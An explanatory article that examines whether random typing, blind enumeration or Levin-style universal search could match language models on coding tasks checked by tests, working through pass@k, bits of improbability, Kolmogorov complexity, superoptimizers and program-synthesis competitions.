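# Monkey-typing baselines: can enumerating random outputs match capable code generation on tasks with a test?

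## The argument that random typing could do it too

A monkey-typing baseline is a comparison between an AI system and a cruder process that produces candidate answers, with little or no regard to the question, until one passes a test. The name comes from the infinite monkey theorem, a result in probability theory that a monkey striking typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any given text, including the works of Shakespeare. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write working programs and formal proofs, both of which a computer can check. One could argue that if a test can be used to identify a correct program, random typing will eventually produce one that passes, so a model's success on such a task may show only that it was allowed a great many attempts.

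People use "monkey-typing baseline" to describe at least three different procedures rather than a single benchmark, and an argument that holds for one procedure can fail for another.

### What the theorem proves

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the typing monkeys in a 1913 article on statistical mechanics, to illustrate something that for practical purposes never happens. If a monkey presses each key on a 50-key keyboard with equal probability, whatever it pressed before, a block of six keystrokes spells "banana" with probability (1/50)^6, or one in 15,625,000,000. The blocks are independent, so the probability that none of the first n blocks is right is (1 − 1/50^6)^n. That probability is about 0.9999 after a million blocks, 0.53 after ten billion and 0.0017 after a hundred billion, and it goes to zero as n grows.

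The proof requires only that every attempt has the same positive chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success then approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, however small p is. But the average number of attempts needed is 1/p, and the proof puts no upper bound on it.

A monkey that types programs has a somewhat easier job than one that types Shakespeare, because many different texts count as correct. A function that adds up a list can use a loop or a built-in command, with any variable names. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave this as a reason to judge generated code by what it does when it runs, since comparing it with one reference text can't account for every equivalent program. So p is the combined probability of every text that passes.

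### Generate and test

In what computer scientists call generate-and-test, a generator (a random typist, an enumerator or a language model) proposes candidates, and a test oracle, an automatic procedure, accepts or rejects each one. A task is verifiable if it has a usable test oracle. Chen and colleagues built a set of such tasks called HumanEval, which contains 164 hand-written programming problems in Python. Each problem describes a function and comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average, that check whether the function returns the right output for a given input. For mathematical proofs in a formal language, the oracle is a proof checker such as Lean, but no comparable oracle exists for a marketing plan.

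The Substack author mpreston argues that the oracle deserves the credit. On this account, monkeys never produce Shakespeare in practice because nobody reads the pages. With a compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run and rejects code it cannot translate, random typing becomes a search that generates a thousand candidates, discards the 999 that fail and keeps the remaining one. mpreston attributes the apparent genius of the result to "selection pressure with a very fast clock".

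This argument overstates what the oracle contributes. An oracle that answers only yes or no lets the generator discard failures but doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, so a uniform random typist's thousandth program is as likely to fail as its first. A batch of a thousand will regularly contain a good program only if the generator already succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and that success rate has to come from something other than the oracle.

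Testing this argument requires a baseline, the score of a deliberately simple method to compare with a system's score. For example, if 95% of messages are not spam, a spam filter that is right 95% of the time does no better than one that lets everything through. Chen and colleagues compared their model Codex, which solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, with two rival systems, the earlier language models GPT-3 (0%) and GPT-J (11.4%). A monkey-typing baseline would instead run a generator with no training on the same tests, with the same attempt budget, which is the number of candidates it may submit for each task.

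### Counting attempts: coverage

A score on a verifiable task means little without the number of attempts allowed. The two are usually reported together as coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates passes. Pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. The same Codex model scored 28.8% with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to the score from letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples.

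One could estimate pass@k by drawing k samples for each task and looking for a pass, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number N of samples per task (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over the tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct sample. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and two pass. Ten different pairs are possible, and three of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

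A shortcut is to compute 1 − (1 − 2/5)², or 0.64, from the observed success rate of 2/5. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it lets the same failed attempt appear twice in one pair. The fraction in the formula is right on average (statisticians say "unbiased") because it counts only distinct attempts, and k distinct, independent attempts all fail with probability exactly (1 − p)^k. With many samples the difference is small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts pass@10 at roughly 0.94 in an example where 50 of 200 samples pass; the formula gives 0.948 and the shortcut gives 0.944. The formula is still in everyday use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on a system of cooperating code-writing models, uses it as the main metric.

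An average over tasks can hide large differences between them. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems for which one Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. With a hundred independent attempts per problem, the model is practically certain to solve the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third. The average rises to about 80%, even though it includes a problem that the model solves only once in two hundred tries.

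### Three different monkeys

The uniform typist is Borel's monkey. It is equally likely to press any key at each stroke, regardless of the task description or the rules of the programming language.

An enumerator tries the entries on a list in order. The list may hold likely answers, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 999 for a puzzle with an answer in that range, or all the programs in some small language, shortest first. The order doesn't depend on the task description or earlier results, so this is blind enumeration, as uniform typing is. But a person chose the list, and a well-chosen list can reflect a lot of knowledge about what answers tend to look like. If a passing program is on the list, the enumerator will reach it after a finite number of steps, and showing this requires no probability theory.

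Unlike a random typist, a language model produces each candidate with a probability that depends on the task. It takes the task description as input and builds the candidate one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution shaped by training on existing text and code. In plain repeated sampling, the model's attempts are independent of one another, as the typist's are.

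The theorem's guarantee is less reliable for a language model than for a random typist. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will reach perfect coverage. Common sampling settings break that condition. Chen and colleagues sampled Codex by keeping, at each step, only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If every passing program needs a token that this rule excludes, no number of attempts will produce one.

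### Who makes the comparison

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, made this argument about o1, a model that OpenAI presented as able to reason. "This is back to a million monkeys typing for a million years," she says in Matteo Wong's *The GPT Era Is Already Ending* (2024), an article in The Atlantic. Wong replies that the technology squeezes those years into seconds. He mentions a programming contest in which an o1 model beat most human entrants only when it had 10,000 submissions per problem, while they had 50. Under the contest's own rules, it placed at the 49th percentile, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Bender gives no count of attempts to support her remark. It fits her wider scepticism in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred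 to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use.

A team at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to write a C compiler. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a book analysing the C standard sentence by sentence, left open whether the company had "commercialised monkeys typing on keyboards" or built an effective sheep herder. Jones first suspected that the code had been copied, because it was so well organised, but searches for a selection of its comments found no matches. Anthropic had not released the prompts, and Jones guessed that the human team had supplied detailed specifications of how the parts should fit together. If so, some of the credit belongs to the people who guided the model.

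Brown and colleagues use the image with approval. They took their title from the theorem, and in a companion post, *Monkey Business*, they call language models "smart monkeys at keyboards". They disagree with Bender mostly about whether the models are "smart". They recommend making many attempts because coverage kept rising as they increased the number of samples by four orders of magnitude.

### The argument in four premises

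None of these writers sets the sceptical argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises.

1. With enough attempts, random typing always produces a candidate that passes the test.
2. The number of attempts this takes is affordable.
3. A candidate that passes the test does the task.
4. AI systems succeed by the same kind of process.

The conclusion is that a reported success on a verifiable task is evidence of search and not of capability.

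Premise 1 is a theorem that needs only mild assumptions. Some passing text must exist, and the oracle must cut off programs that run forever and count them as failures. The other three premises need evidence.

Borel originally used the image of typing monkeys to illustrate what is practically impossible, and Brown and colleagues likewise caution that repeated sampling from language models is practical only if coverage improves within a feasible budget. Jones's calculation for the compiler shows how much the number of tries can depend on intermediate tests. The source code has 351 files. If each file had a 90% chance of being correct, all of them would be correct together about once in 10^16 tries. If the work is instead split into 32 phases of 11 files and each phase is tested separately, a phase comes out right 31% of the time (Jones's post prints 3.1%, but the next step uses the correct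 figure). Thirteen tries then give a 99% chance of at least one correct version of a phase, which makes 416 tries across all 32 phases. But the calculation assumes a generator that gets a whole file right 90% of the time, a rough figure Jones takes from the best results on coding benchmarks, and a uniform random typist's success rate is far lower.

The work of checking outputs should be counted as well. In *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, the software developer Ayende argues that making code easier to generate has only shifted the work to verification, because a new line of code has almost no value until someone has established that it can be trusted.

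Whether passing the test means doing the task depends on the test. mpreston treats passing as the ground truth for code. That is too generous, because a compiler will accept many programs that do the wrong thing, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists heavy dependence on the quality of the unit tests among the limits of metrics such as pass@k. A candidate that passes the test without doing the task is a false positive. Giving up premise 3 does not help the case for the AI systems, though, because a weak test is easier for a monkey to pass and also makes a model's pass weaker evidence that it did the task.

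The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the one people still disagree about most openly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of whether these systems reason as far from settled. The monkey argument requires only that the generator's chance of success per attempt be low enough, and depend little enough on the task, for the number of attempts to explain the result. We can measure this. It must also be true of the same generator that makes premise 2 true. An argument that relies on the uniform typist for the guarantee of success and on a language model for the practical amount of computation does not establish the conclusion for either one.

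## How many attempts blind enumeration needs

Premise 2 of the monkey argument is that random typing reaches a passing candidate within an affordable number of attempts. For a generator with a single-attempt success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of attempts needed varies widely around its average of 1/p. When p is small, a typist who makes 1/p attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and reaching a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p attempts.

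Because 1/p soon runs to hundreds of digits, its base-2 logarithm, the bits of improbability, is easier to work with. A success with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits improbable, the same as tossing ten heads in a row. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts. When a candidate must get several independent things right, their probabilities multiply, so the bits add. On the hardest of the three HumanEval problems described earlier, one Codex sample in 200 passed, which is 7.6 bits.

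An attempt budget can also be expressed in bits. A budget of 2^b attempts is roughly enough to find a success that has probability 2^-b per attempt, so a computer that is a thousand times faster adds only about 10 bits.

Trying candidates systematically, without repeats, saves only a factor of two, or one bit, over typing at random. If exactly one of N candidates passes, systematic enumeration finds it after about N/2 attempts on average, while random typing takes N. Guessing part of the answer first saves nothing. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) shows this with a hidden string of n bits. A program can guess the first k bits and then try every combination of the rest. That leaves only 2^(n−k) strings to try, but the guess is right with probability 2^−k, and dividing the number of strings by that probability gives 2^n for any k.

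### A function that adds two numbers

One example task is to complete a Python function that returns the sum of its two inputs, a and b. The template already contains the word `return`, and a typist fills in the rest by choosing each character uniformly at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters. There are 95³ = 857,375 possible three-character texts, and two of them, `a+b` and `b+a`, are correct. The typist therefore succeeds about once in 430,000 attempts (18.7 bits). At a million tests a second, that takes less than half a second on average.

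A random 100-keystroke text passes with a probability of at least 2/95⁴, about 1 in 41 million, or 25 bits. Typing any particular 100-character text is far less likely, at 95^−100, or 657 bits, but here only the first four keystrokes have to be right. In Python, # begins a comment, which the computer ignores, so `a+b#` or `b+a#` followed by any 96 characters passes. Other openings work too, so the true rate is slightly higher. For example, a single extra space can go in any of four places, but each of these variants needs one more correct keystroke, and together they raise the rate by only about 4%.

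The number of attempts depends mainly on the length of the shortest passing core (the part of the text that has to be right), not on the length of the file. Each character in the core multiplies the expected number of attempts by 95, which adds 6.6 bits. For example, `sorted(set(a))` and `sorted({*a})` both list the distinct items of `a` in order, but the second is two characters shorter, so random typing produces it 9,025 times as often.

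The following table shows the longest core that various budgets exhaust, in the sense that the generator can try every text of that length.

| Attempt budget | Attempts | Bits | Longest core exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 submissions per problem that o1 had in a programming contest | 10^4 | 13 | 2 characters |
| A million tests a second for a day | 8.6 × 10^10 | 36 | 5 characters |
| A billion tests a second for a year | 3.2 × 10^16 | 55 | 8 characters |
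| A billion tests a second since the Big Bang | 4.4 × 10^26 | 88 | 13 characters |

Some useful code fits into 13 characters. `s==s[::-1]` checks whether a text reads the same backwards. It has 10 characters, and trying all texts of that length at a billion tests a second takes 1,900 years. `sum(a)/len(a)`, which computes the average of a list, has 13 characters, and trying all texts of that length takes 1.6 billion years. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor can be written in 18 characters as `b and f(b,a%b)or a`, where `f` is the function itself. Trying all texts of that length would take about a billion times the age of the universe.

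These figures count a single text, although many different programs pass. Counting the others makes little difference, because each doubling of the number of passing cores removes only one bit. If a million different cores of the same length all pass, that removes 20 bits, or about three characters. Free choice of names doesn't help much either. A local variable can have any of 53 one-character names in Python, but every later use has to match the first, so the choice removes less than 6 bits per variable.

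For a uniform typist, premise 2 therefore holds only for cores of up to about eight characters on realistic budgets and about 13 on absurdly large ones.

### A finite number of monkeys

*A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) does a similar calculation for prose. It assumes a keyboard with 30 keys and chimpanzees that press one key every second for a working life of a billion seconds (a little over 30 years). A given text of L characters takes about 30^L keystrokes to appear, on average. With M chimpanzees typing at once, the expected time falls by a factor of M.

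A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime, and at least one of the 200,000 or so now alive would almost certainly type it. The probability that any of them would type the 23 characters of "I chimp, therefore I am" is about 2 × 10^−20. Woodcock and Falletta then let a constant population of 200,000 type until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10^100 years away. "I chimp, therefore I am" becomes practically certain, but the probability is around 10^−15,043 for the children's book *Curious George*, at about 1,800 words, and around 10^−7,448,254 for the works of Shakespeare. They conclude that the infinite theorem gives a misleading picture of a finite universe.

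On these assumptions, the chimpanzees would press about 6.4 × 10^112 keys between today and the heat death of the universe. That number of keystrokes corresponds to 375 bits, enough to extend the text they can type from "Bananas" to about 76 characters, or roughly one line of print.

Woodcock and Falletta require an exact match to one text. A long program is much easier to hit than these figures imply if a short part of it passes the test on its own. Otherwise, it is about as hard to hit as prose of the same length.

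### Random programs in place of random text

A monkey's odds of producing a given output can improve if its keystrokes are run as a program. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, compares two ways of producing digits of pi on a 50-key keyboard. Typing 2,400 digits directly has a probability of 1/50^2400, or about 13,500 bits of improbability. A C program that calculates digits of pi takes only 158 characters, so the probability of typing it is 1/50^158, or about 890 bits. Running the keystrokes as a program therefore removes more than 12,000 bits of improbability, but a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would cover only about 89 bits.

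The general version of this comparison uses Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Now suppose that a computer reads random bits until they form a complete program, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Any particular program p of |p| bits then comes up with probability 2^−|p|, and the probability that the computer prints x is the sum over all the programs that print it:

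m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* defines the term this way. The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x). There are many longer programs, but in 1974 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proved that together they raise the total by at most a constant factor. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) credits algorithmic probability to Ray Solomonoff and calls Levin's result the coding theorem. The theorem means that an output's bits of improbability for a monkey at a computer are roughly its complexity K(x), however long the output is.

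This can make a large difference even for data that look random. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and the colours of the central cell follow no visible pattern. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a 74.5-bit program that produces the first 500 colours. Coin tosses would produce the same sequence with probability 2^−500.

But the computer helps only with outputs that have a short description, and most texts don't have one. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c+1) programs that are at least c bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even 10 bits. Working software is much more regular than a typical string, so its complexity is lower than its length in characters suggests. No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, so nobody can calculate how much lower.

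The choice of programming language also matters. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, which theorists usually ignore. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small when measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but every extra 100 bits multiplies the number of attempts a monkey needs by about 10^30.

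### Levin's universal search

Algorithmic probability leaves out running time. A monkey that types random programs and runs each one to the end will soon get stuck on a program that never stops. Achille and Soatto show that even if every program stops, the average running time of a randomly drawn program is infinite. This is because infinitely many programs run for a number of steps equal to one over their probability, and each adds one step to the average.

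Levin's solution was to ration the time. It applies to search problems, in which one has an input x and wants an answer y that a fast test oracle will accept. The procedure, called universal search or Levin search, goes through programs that might produce y, and gives each program a share of the computing time proportional to 2^−l, where l is the program's length in bits. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that needs only one processor:

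1. Set the time budget T to 2 steps.
2. Take every program of up to log₂ T bits, shortest first, and run it on the input for at most T × 2^−l steps, including the time to check its answer.
3. If the oracle accepts an answer, stop.
4. Otherwise, double T and go back to step 2.

When T is 16, for instance, a one-bit program runs for up to 8 steps, a two-bit program for up to 4, a three-bit program for up to 2 and a four-bit program for up to 1. Since no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^−l add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so a round never takes more than T steps.

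Suppose that some program of 10 bits solves the problem in 1,000 steps. Its share of each round is 1/1,024, so it first has enough time when T reaches 2^20, or 1,048,576 steps. All the earlier rounds together take less time than this last one, and the whole search ends within 2.1 million steps. In general, if a program p has length l(p) and takes time t(p) to find an answer and have it checked, Levin search takes at most a small multiple of

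2^l(p) × t(p)

steps. Chedid attributes this short proof to Solomonoff. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the actual cost depends on whichever one has the best combination of length and speed. The person running the search doesn't need to know which program that is, or even that anyone has written it.

The factor 2^l(p) depends on the solving program and not on the input, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant. If a puzzle's answer is 5,000 bits long, enumerating the answers takes up to 2^5000 attempts, and each additional bit doubles that number. If a program of l bits solves such puzzles at every size, Levin search is at most about 2^l times slower than that program, no matter how large the puzzles become. So if fast algorithms exist for the hard problems known as NP-complete, Levin search is already one of them, in the sense that its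 running time grows no faster than theirs.

Levin published the result in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), a two-page note that the journal received in June 1972. Trakhtenbrot (1984), a history of Soviet research on brute-force search, includes a translation in its appendix. Theorem 2 of the note states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is "optimal up to multiplication by a constant", plus a term comparable with the length of the input. Levin gave no proof, which is partly why hardly anyone knew of the theorem for years, according to *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract and was more interested in the note's other theorem, on how search problems reduce to one another. Levin rushed the work into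 print because trouble with the Communist authorities might have cut off access to journals.

Universal search is the strongest formal version of the monkey claim. It fixes the order in which it tries programs, and the time it allows each one, before anyone chooses a task, so it is a form of blind enumeration, although each program may read the task description once it is running. It needs no training or subject knowledge. For any task with a fast test oracle, it matches the best possible specialist up to a constant factor, so one could fairly say that, in this sense, a monkey can do anything a capable system can do on such a task.

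### How large the constant is

Whether this helps premise 2 depends on the size of 2^l(p). A 1,000-bit program is 125 bytes, about two lines of ordinary code. For a solver of that length, the constant is 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, so the search could take that many steps even if the solver itself finished in one. A computer running a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27.

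Computing power also limits how long a solver the search could find. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would complete about 2^85 steps in a year. If the solver takes a million steps (about 2^20) to run, the search could find one at most about 64 bits long, or eight characters.

A trained neural network is a far longer program. Even a small language model, with some 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) at 16 bits each, takes up about 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. The constant for such a solver is 2^(10^10), a number with about three billion digits.

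This is an upper limit, because a shorter program might do the same job, such as one that contains instructions for training the network instead of the finished network. That program would also need the training data or some way to generate them, and training time would count towards t(p). Even on the very optimistic assumption that a complete learning program needed no data and fitted into 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes), the constant would still be more than 10^30,000.

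The bound favours short programs over fast ones. If one program takes a million times longer to run than another but is 20 bits shorter, the search takes about as long to find either. Levin's measure of this trade-off, Kt, is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p) among the programs that produce the answer, and the search takes about 2^Kt steps. For a single coding task, a program that prints one correct answer is enough, so the search doesn't need to find a general solver. It then takes about two to the power of the length in bits of the shortest description of a passing program, multiplied by the time taken to print and test that program. This is the computer-assisted version of the passing core in the addition example, and it grows just as fast.

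Levin doubts that the constant factors in optimal search, which the theory ignores, have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet they can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin infers that people must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. Levin acknowledges that each wasted bit in a program's encoding doubles the search time, so the search would need an exceptionally concise programming language. Levin has "just a feeling" that brains have one, and leaves open whether any algorithm for these problems comes within a factor of ten of the best possible speed.

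Even if Levin is right, the monkey argument still fails. A language in which good solvers are only a few dozen bits long already favours good solvers. Evolution or a designer had to select that language, and a monkey typing in it would succeed because of that selection.

### Removing the multiplicative constant

In 2002, Marcus Hutter showed that one can avoid the large multiplicative constant altogether. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* starts from a formal specification of the problem, or from a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program that provably computes the same thing. It runs three processes side by side:

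- One process takes 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible mathematical proofs, in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program is equivalent to the original and has a certain limit on its running time, the process adds that program to a list.
- Another 10% goes to calculating what these time limits are for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program that currently has the lowest limit, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a switch to a better program whenever the list offers one.

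Hutter proves that, for any program p on the list with time limit t_p(x), the whole procedure takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps on an input x. For large inputs, the first term usually dominates, so the method is only about five times slower than the fastest program that has a suitable proof. It also covers problems that Levin search handles badly, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices), where checking an answer can take about as long as finding it.

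The exponential factors are now in the other terms. The constant d_p contains a factor of two to the power of the program's length plus the length of its time limit. The additive constant c_p is 40 × 2^(l+1) times a term that grows with l², where l is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of just 1,000 bits, the first two factors alone come to almost 10^303. The algorithm incurs c_p only once for each input, but the factor of 5 matters only when c_p is small by comparison with the rest of the running time, and no realistic input is large enough for that. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning about the notation that computer scientists use to hide constants, which treats 10^42 the same as 1. The algorithm also finds only programs that have a proof of correctness, and Hutter says it doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

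### What could make the search shorter

Levin's and Hutter's bounds are upper limits on search time, so they leave open whether a cleverer blind method could avoid exponential growth with program length. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, examined whether the growth could be made polynomial, so that doubling the solver's length would multiply the search time by perhaps four or eight instead of squaring it.

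Silva proves a limit in the other direction for methods that learn about a candidate only from its score. In one construction, a program works like a combination lock, with k open settings that each have two options and all affect the output. Every wrong combination scores zero, even if only one setting is wrong. A search that uses only the scores needs (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, which is about 550 billion for 40 settings. A method that also uses the target output can avoid this exponential search, because the first number in that output is enough to work out all 40 settings, with a few arithmetic operations for each.

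Silva also derives what the paper calls a conservation law. Building in knowledge of the problem's structure can shorten a search, but each bit of knowledge removes at most one bit of search. Together, the knowledge and the remaining search must add up to nearly the length of the shortest program that produces the target. With no built-in knowledge, the minimum number of attempts is close to Levin's upper bound of 2^K. This worst-case result depends on fairly strict conditions, including that a single program must produce the target and that the score must reveal only whether a candidate reproduces it exactly. Scores that give credit for partial success can make a search much easier. For an oracle that answers only yes or no, the result supports the conclusion from the typing examples that a blind generator has no general way to avoid an exponential number of attempts.

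Prior knowledge can shorten the search. In 1985, as Chedid describes it, Solomonoff proposed that a machine keep its solutions to earlier problems and refer to them when it builds a new program. A solver that would take 1,000 bits to write from scratch might then take only 40, as a list of references to earlier solutions. The search would fall from about 10^301 attempts to about a trillion, which a fast computer can manage.

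Achille and Soatto apply the same reasoning to language models. They prove that the largest speed-up a universal solver can get from its training data, measured in bits, equals the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Training therefore reduces the exponent. They also accept the sceptical point that a system with unlimited time can solve any verifiable task by brute force without having learned anything, so they recommend judging systems by their success per unit of time or computation.

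For premise 2, this means universal search is feasible only when someone has supplied most of the bits in advance. Training can supply them, and so can designing a small programming language in which the useful programs are very short. Hutter notes that people have used Levin search successfully when they applied it with care.

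## Where enumerating programs has worked

Enumeration becomes practical when the programming language is so small and so well suited to the task that about 20 or 30 bits can specify a useful program. Since the 1980s, people have searched such languages for fast machine code, logical formulas, puzzle solutions and bug fixes. In some of these searches, an untrained generator matched or beat more sophisticated methods, and those results are the best evidence for the monkey argument.

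### The shortest machine code

A superoptimizer takes a short piece of machine code and looks for the shortest piece that does the same job. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, described one for the Motorola 68020 processor. It tries every one-instruction program built from a chosen list of instructions, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until it finds one whose outputs match the original's.

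Massalin's first test compared programs as logical formulas and could check only about 40 candidates a second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, which raised the speed to 50,000 candidates a second. For a function that returns the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1), the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, and most wrong programs failed on the first or second of these. Programs that passed all three then had to give the right answer for every number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin checked the winning programs by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one.

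For the sign function, a C compiler produced nine instructions and clever programmers could manage with six, but the superoptimizer found a version with four. On Intel's 8086 processor, three are enough:

1. `cwd` sets the register dx to −1 if the number in ax is negative, and to 0 otherwise.
2. `neg ax` reverses the sign of the number. As a side effect, it sets a one-bit "carry" to 1 unless the number is zero.
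3. `adc dx,dx` doubles dx and adds the carry.

A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1. The program never compares the number with anything, although most programmers would start with a comparison.

The longest programs from a single search had 12 instructions and took several hours to find. Five hours at 50,000 candidates a second is 900 million candidates, or about 30 bits, which is far too few to cover all programs of that length. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that Massalin had to restrict the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. Even with ten kinds, there are 10^12 sequences of 12 instructions, before counting the choice of registers. Massalin saved time by skipping any candidate that contained a wasteful sequence, such as copying the same value to the same place twice. To get a longer program,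 an 18-instruction converter from decimal to binary, Massalin ran the search in three parts.

The superoptimizer's search is dumb but exhaustive, so it doesn't depend on luck, although the programmer Russ Cox wrote that it "works by sheer dumb luck" (Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*).

The short list of instructions matters a great deal. Modern 64-bit Intel-type processors have nearly 400 kinds of instruction, some with as many as ten variants. With that many, Schkufza and colleagues consider even a particular five-instruction program out of reach of brute force.

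Their own system, STOKE, searches a large part of this bigger language by making random changes to a program. It counts how many output bits the program gets wrong on a set of test inputs, 32 by default. It always keeps a change that reduces the errors and sometimes keeps one that increases them. A theorem prover checks the programs that pass every test. STOKE had 30 minutes to find correct programs and 30 minutes to make them faster, on a cluster of 40 dual-core processors. For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, it found an 11-instruction program that ran 1.6 times as fast as the GCC compiler's output at a high optimisation setting, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible sequences of 11 instructions drawn from 400 kinds, or 95 bits.

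STOKE makes random changes guided by the error count, so it is not a blind enumerator. Schkufza and colleagues tried a stricter count that gave no credit for a correct value in the wrong register. In the time the more generous count needed to reach a correct program, the strict one did only slightly better than pure random search. STOKE also failed to build three of its bit-manipulation benchmarks from scratch, including one that rounds a number up to the next power of two. For that benchmark, a program that always returns zero scores well because it gets all but one bit of each answer right, but no series of small improvements leads from it to a correct program.

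### Small grammars and duplicate programs

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a logical specification of what a function must do and a grammar that lists the pieces it may be built from. A solver looks for an expression that satisfies both. Researchers started an annual competition between solvers in 2014. In the 2015 and 2018 rounds, each solver had an hour per task on a four-core processor, and the organisers' software checked its answer against the grammar and the specification.

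An enumerative solver, which tries expressions in order of size, won the first competition by solving 126 of 241 tasks. The following year it came second in the general track with 139 of 309, according to *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2016). The winner, CVC4, relied on automated logical reasoning and solved 179. However, the enumerative solver completed five of six robot motion-planning tasks and CVC4 completed two, according to *Using SyGuS to Synthesize Reactive Motion Plans* (2016).

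Enumeration remained part of the best solvers. In *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019), the top two solvers in the general track solved 448 and 420 of 598 tasks, and both combined enumeration with other methods. *CVC4SY for SyGuS-COMP 2019* (Reynolds, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) still described part of the CVC4 solver as a "highly optimized brute-force algorithm". Their competitors were also hand-built search programs, so these results don't show that enumeration could match a language model.

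The grammar greatly affects the number of candidates. One task asks for a function that takes a 32-bit number and turns off its rightmost unbroken run of 1s, so that 01101100 becomes 01100000. One solution, `((x | (x-1)) + 1) & x`, uses four operations. The competition offered this task with three grammars. The smallest has four operations and two basic values, x and 1, and allows 114,688 expressions that use four operations (about 17 bits). The largest has 13 operations that take two inputs and five basic values, and allows about 1.25 billion such expressions (30 bits), not counting those with one-input operations. The specification is the same in each case, but the largest grammar multiplies the work by about 11,000 compared with the smallest.

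Solvers also save work by keeping only one of the expressions that give the same results on the test inputs so far. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the grammar contains x, y, 0, 1 and addition, and the only test input is x = 0, y = 1. On this input, 0 gives the same result as x, and 1 the same as y, so the solver discards both constants. It then has four sums to try instead of 16. Three of them give 0 or 1 again, so it keeps only y + y. The saving grows with expression size because the solver builds larger expressions only from those it has kept. The number of expressions still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

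The test inputs come from failed candidates. When the task is to find the larger of two numbers, the search might go like this:

| Candidate | Input on which it fails |
|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y, else x | none |

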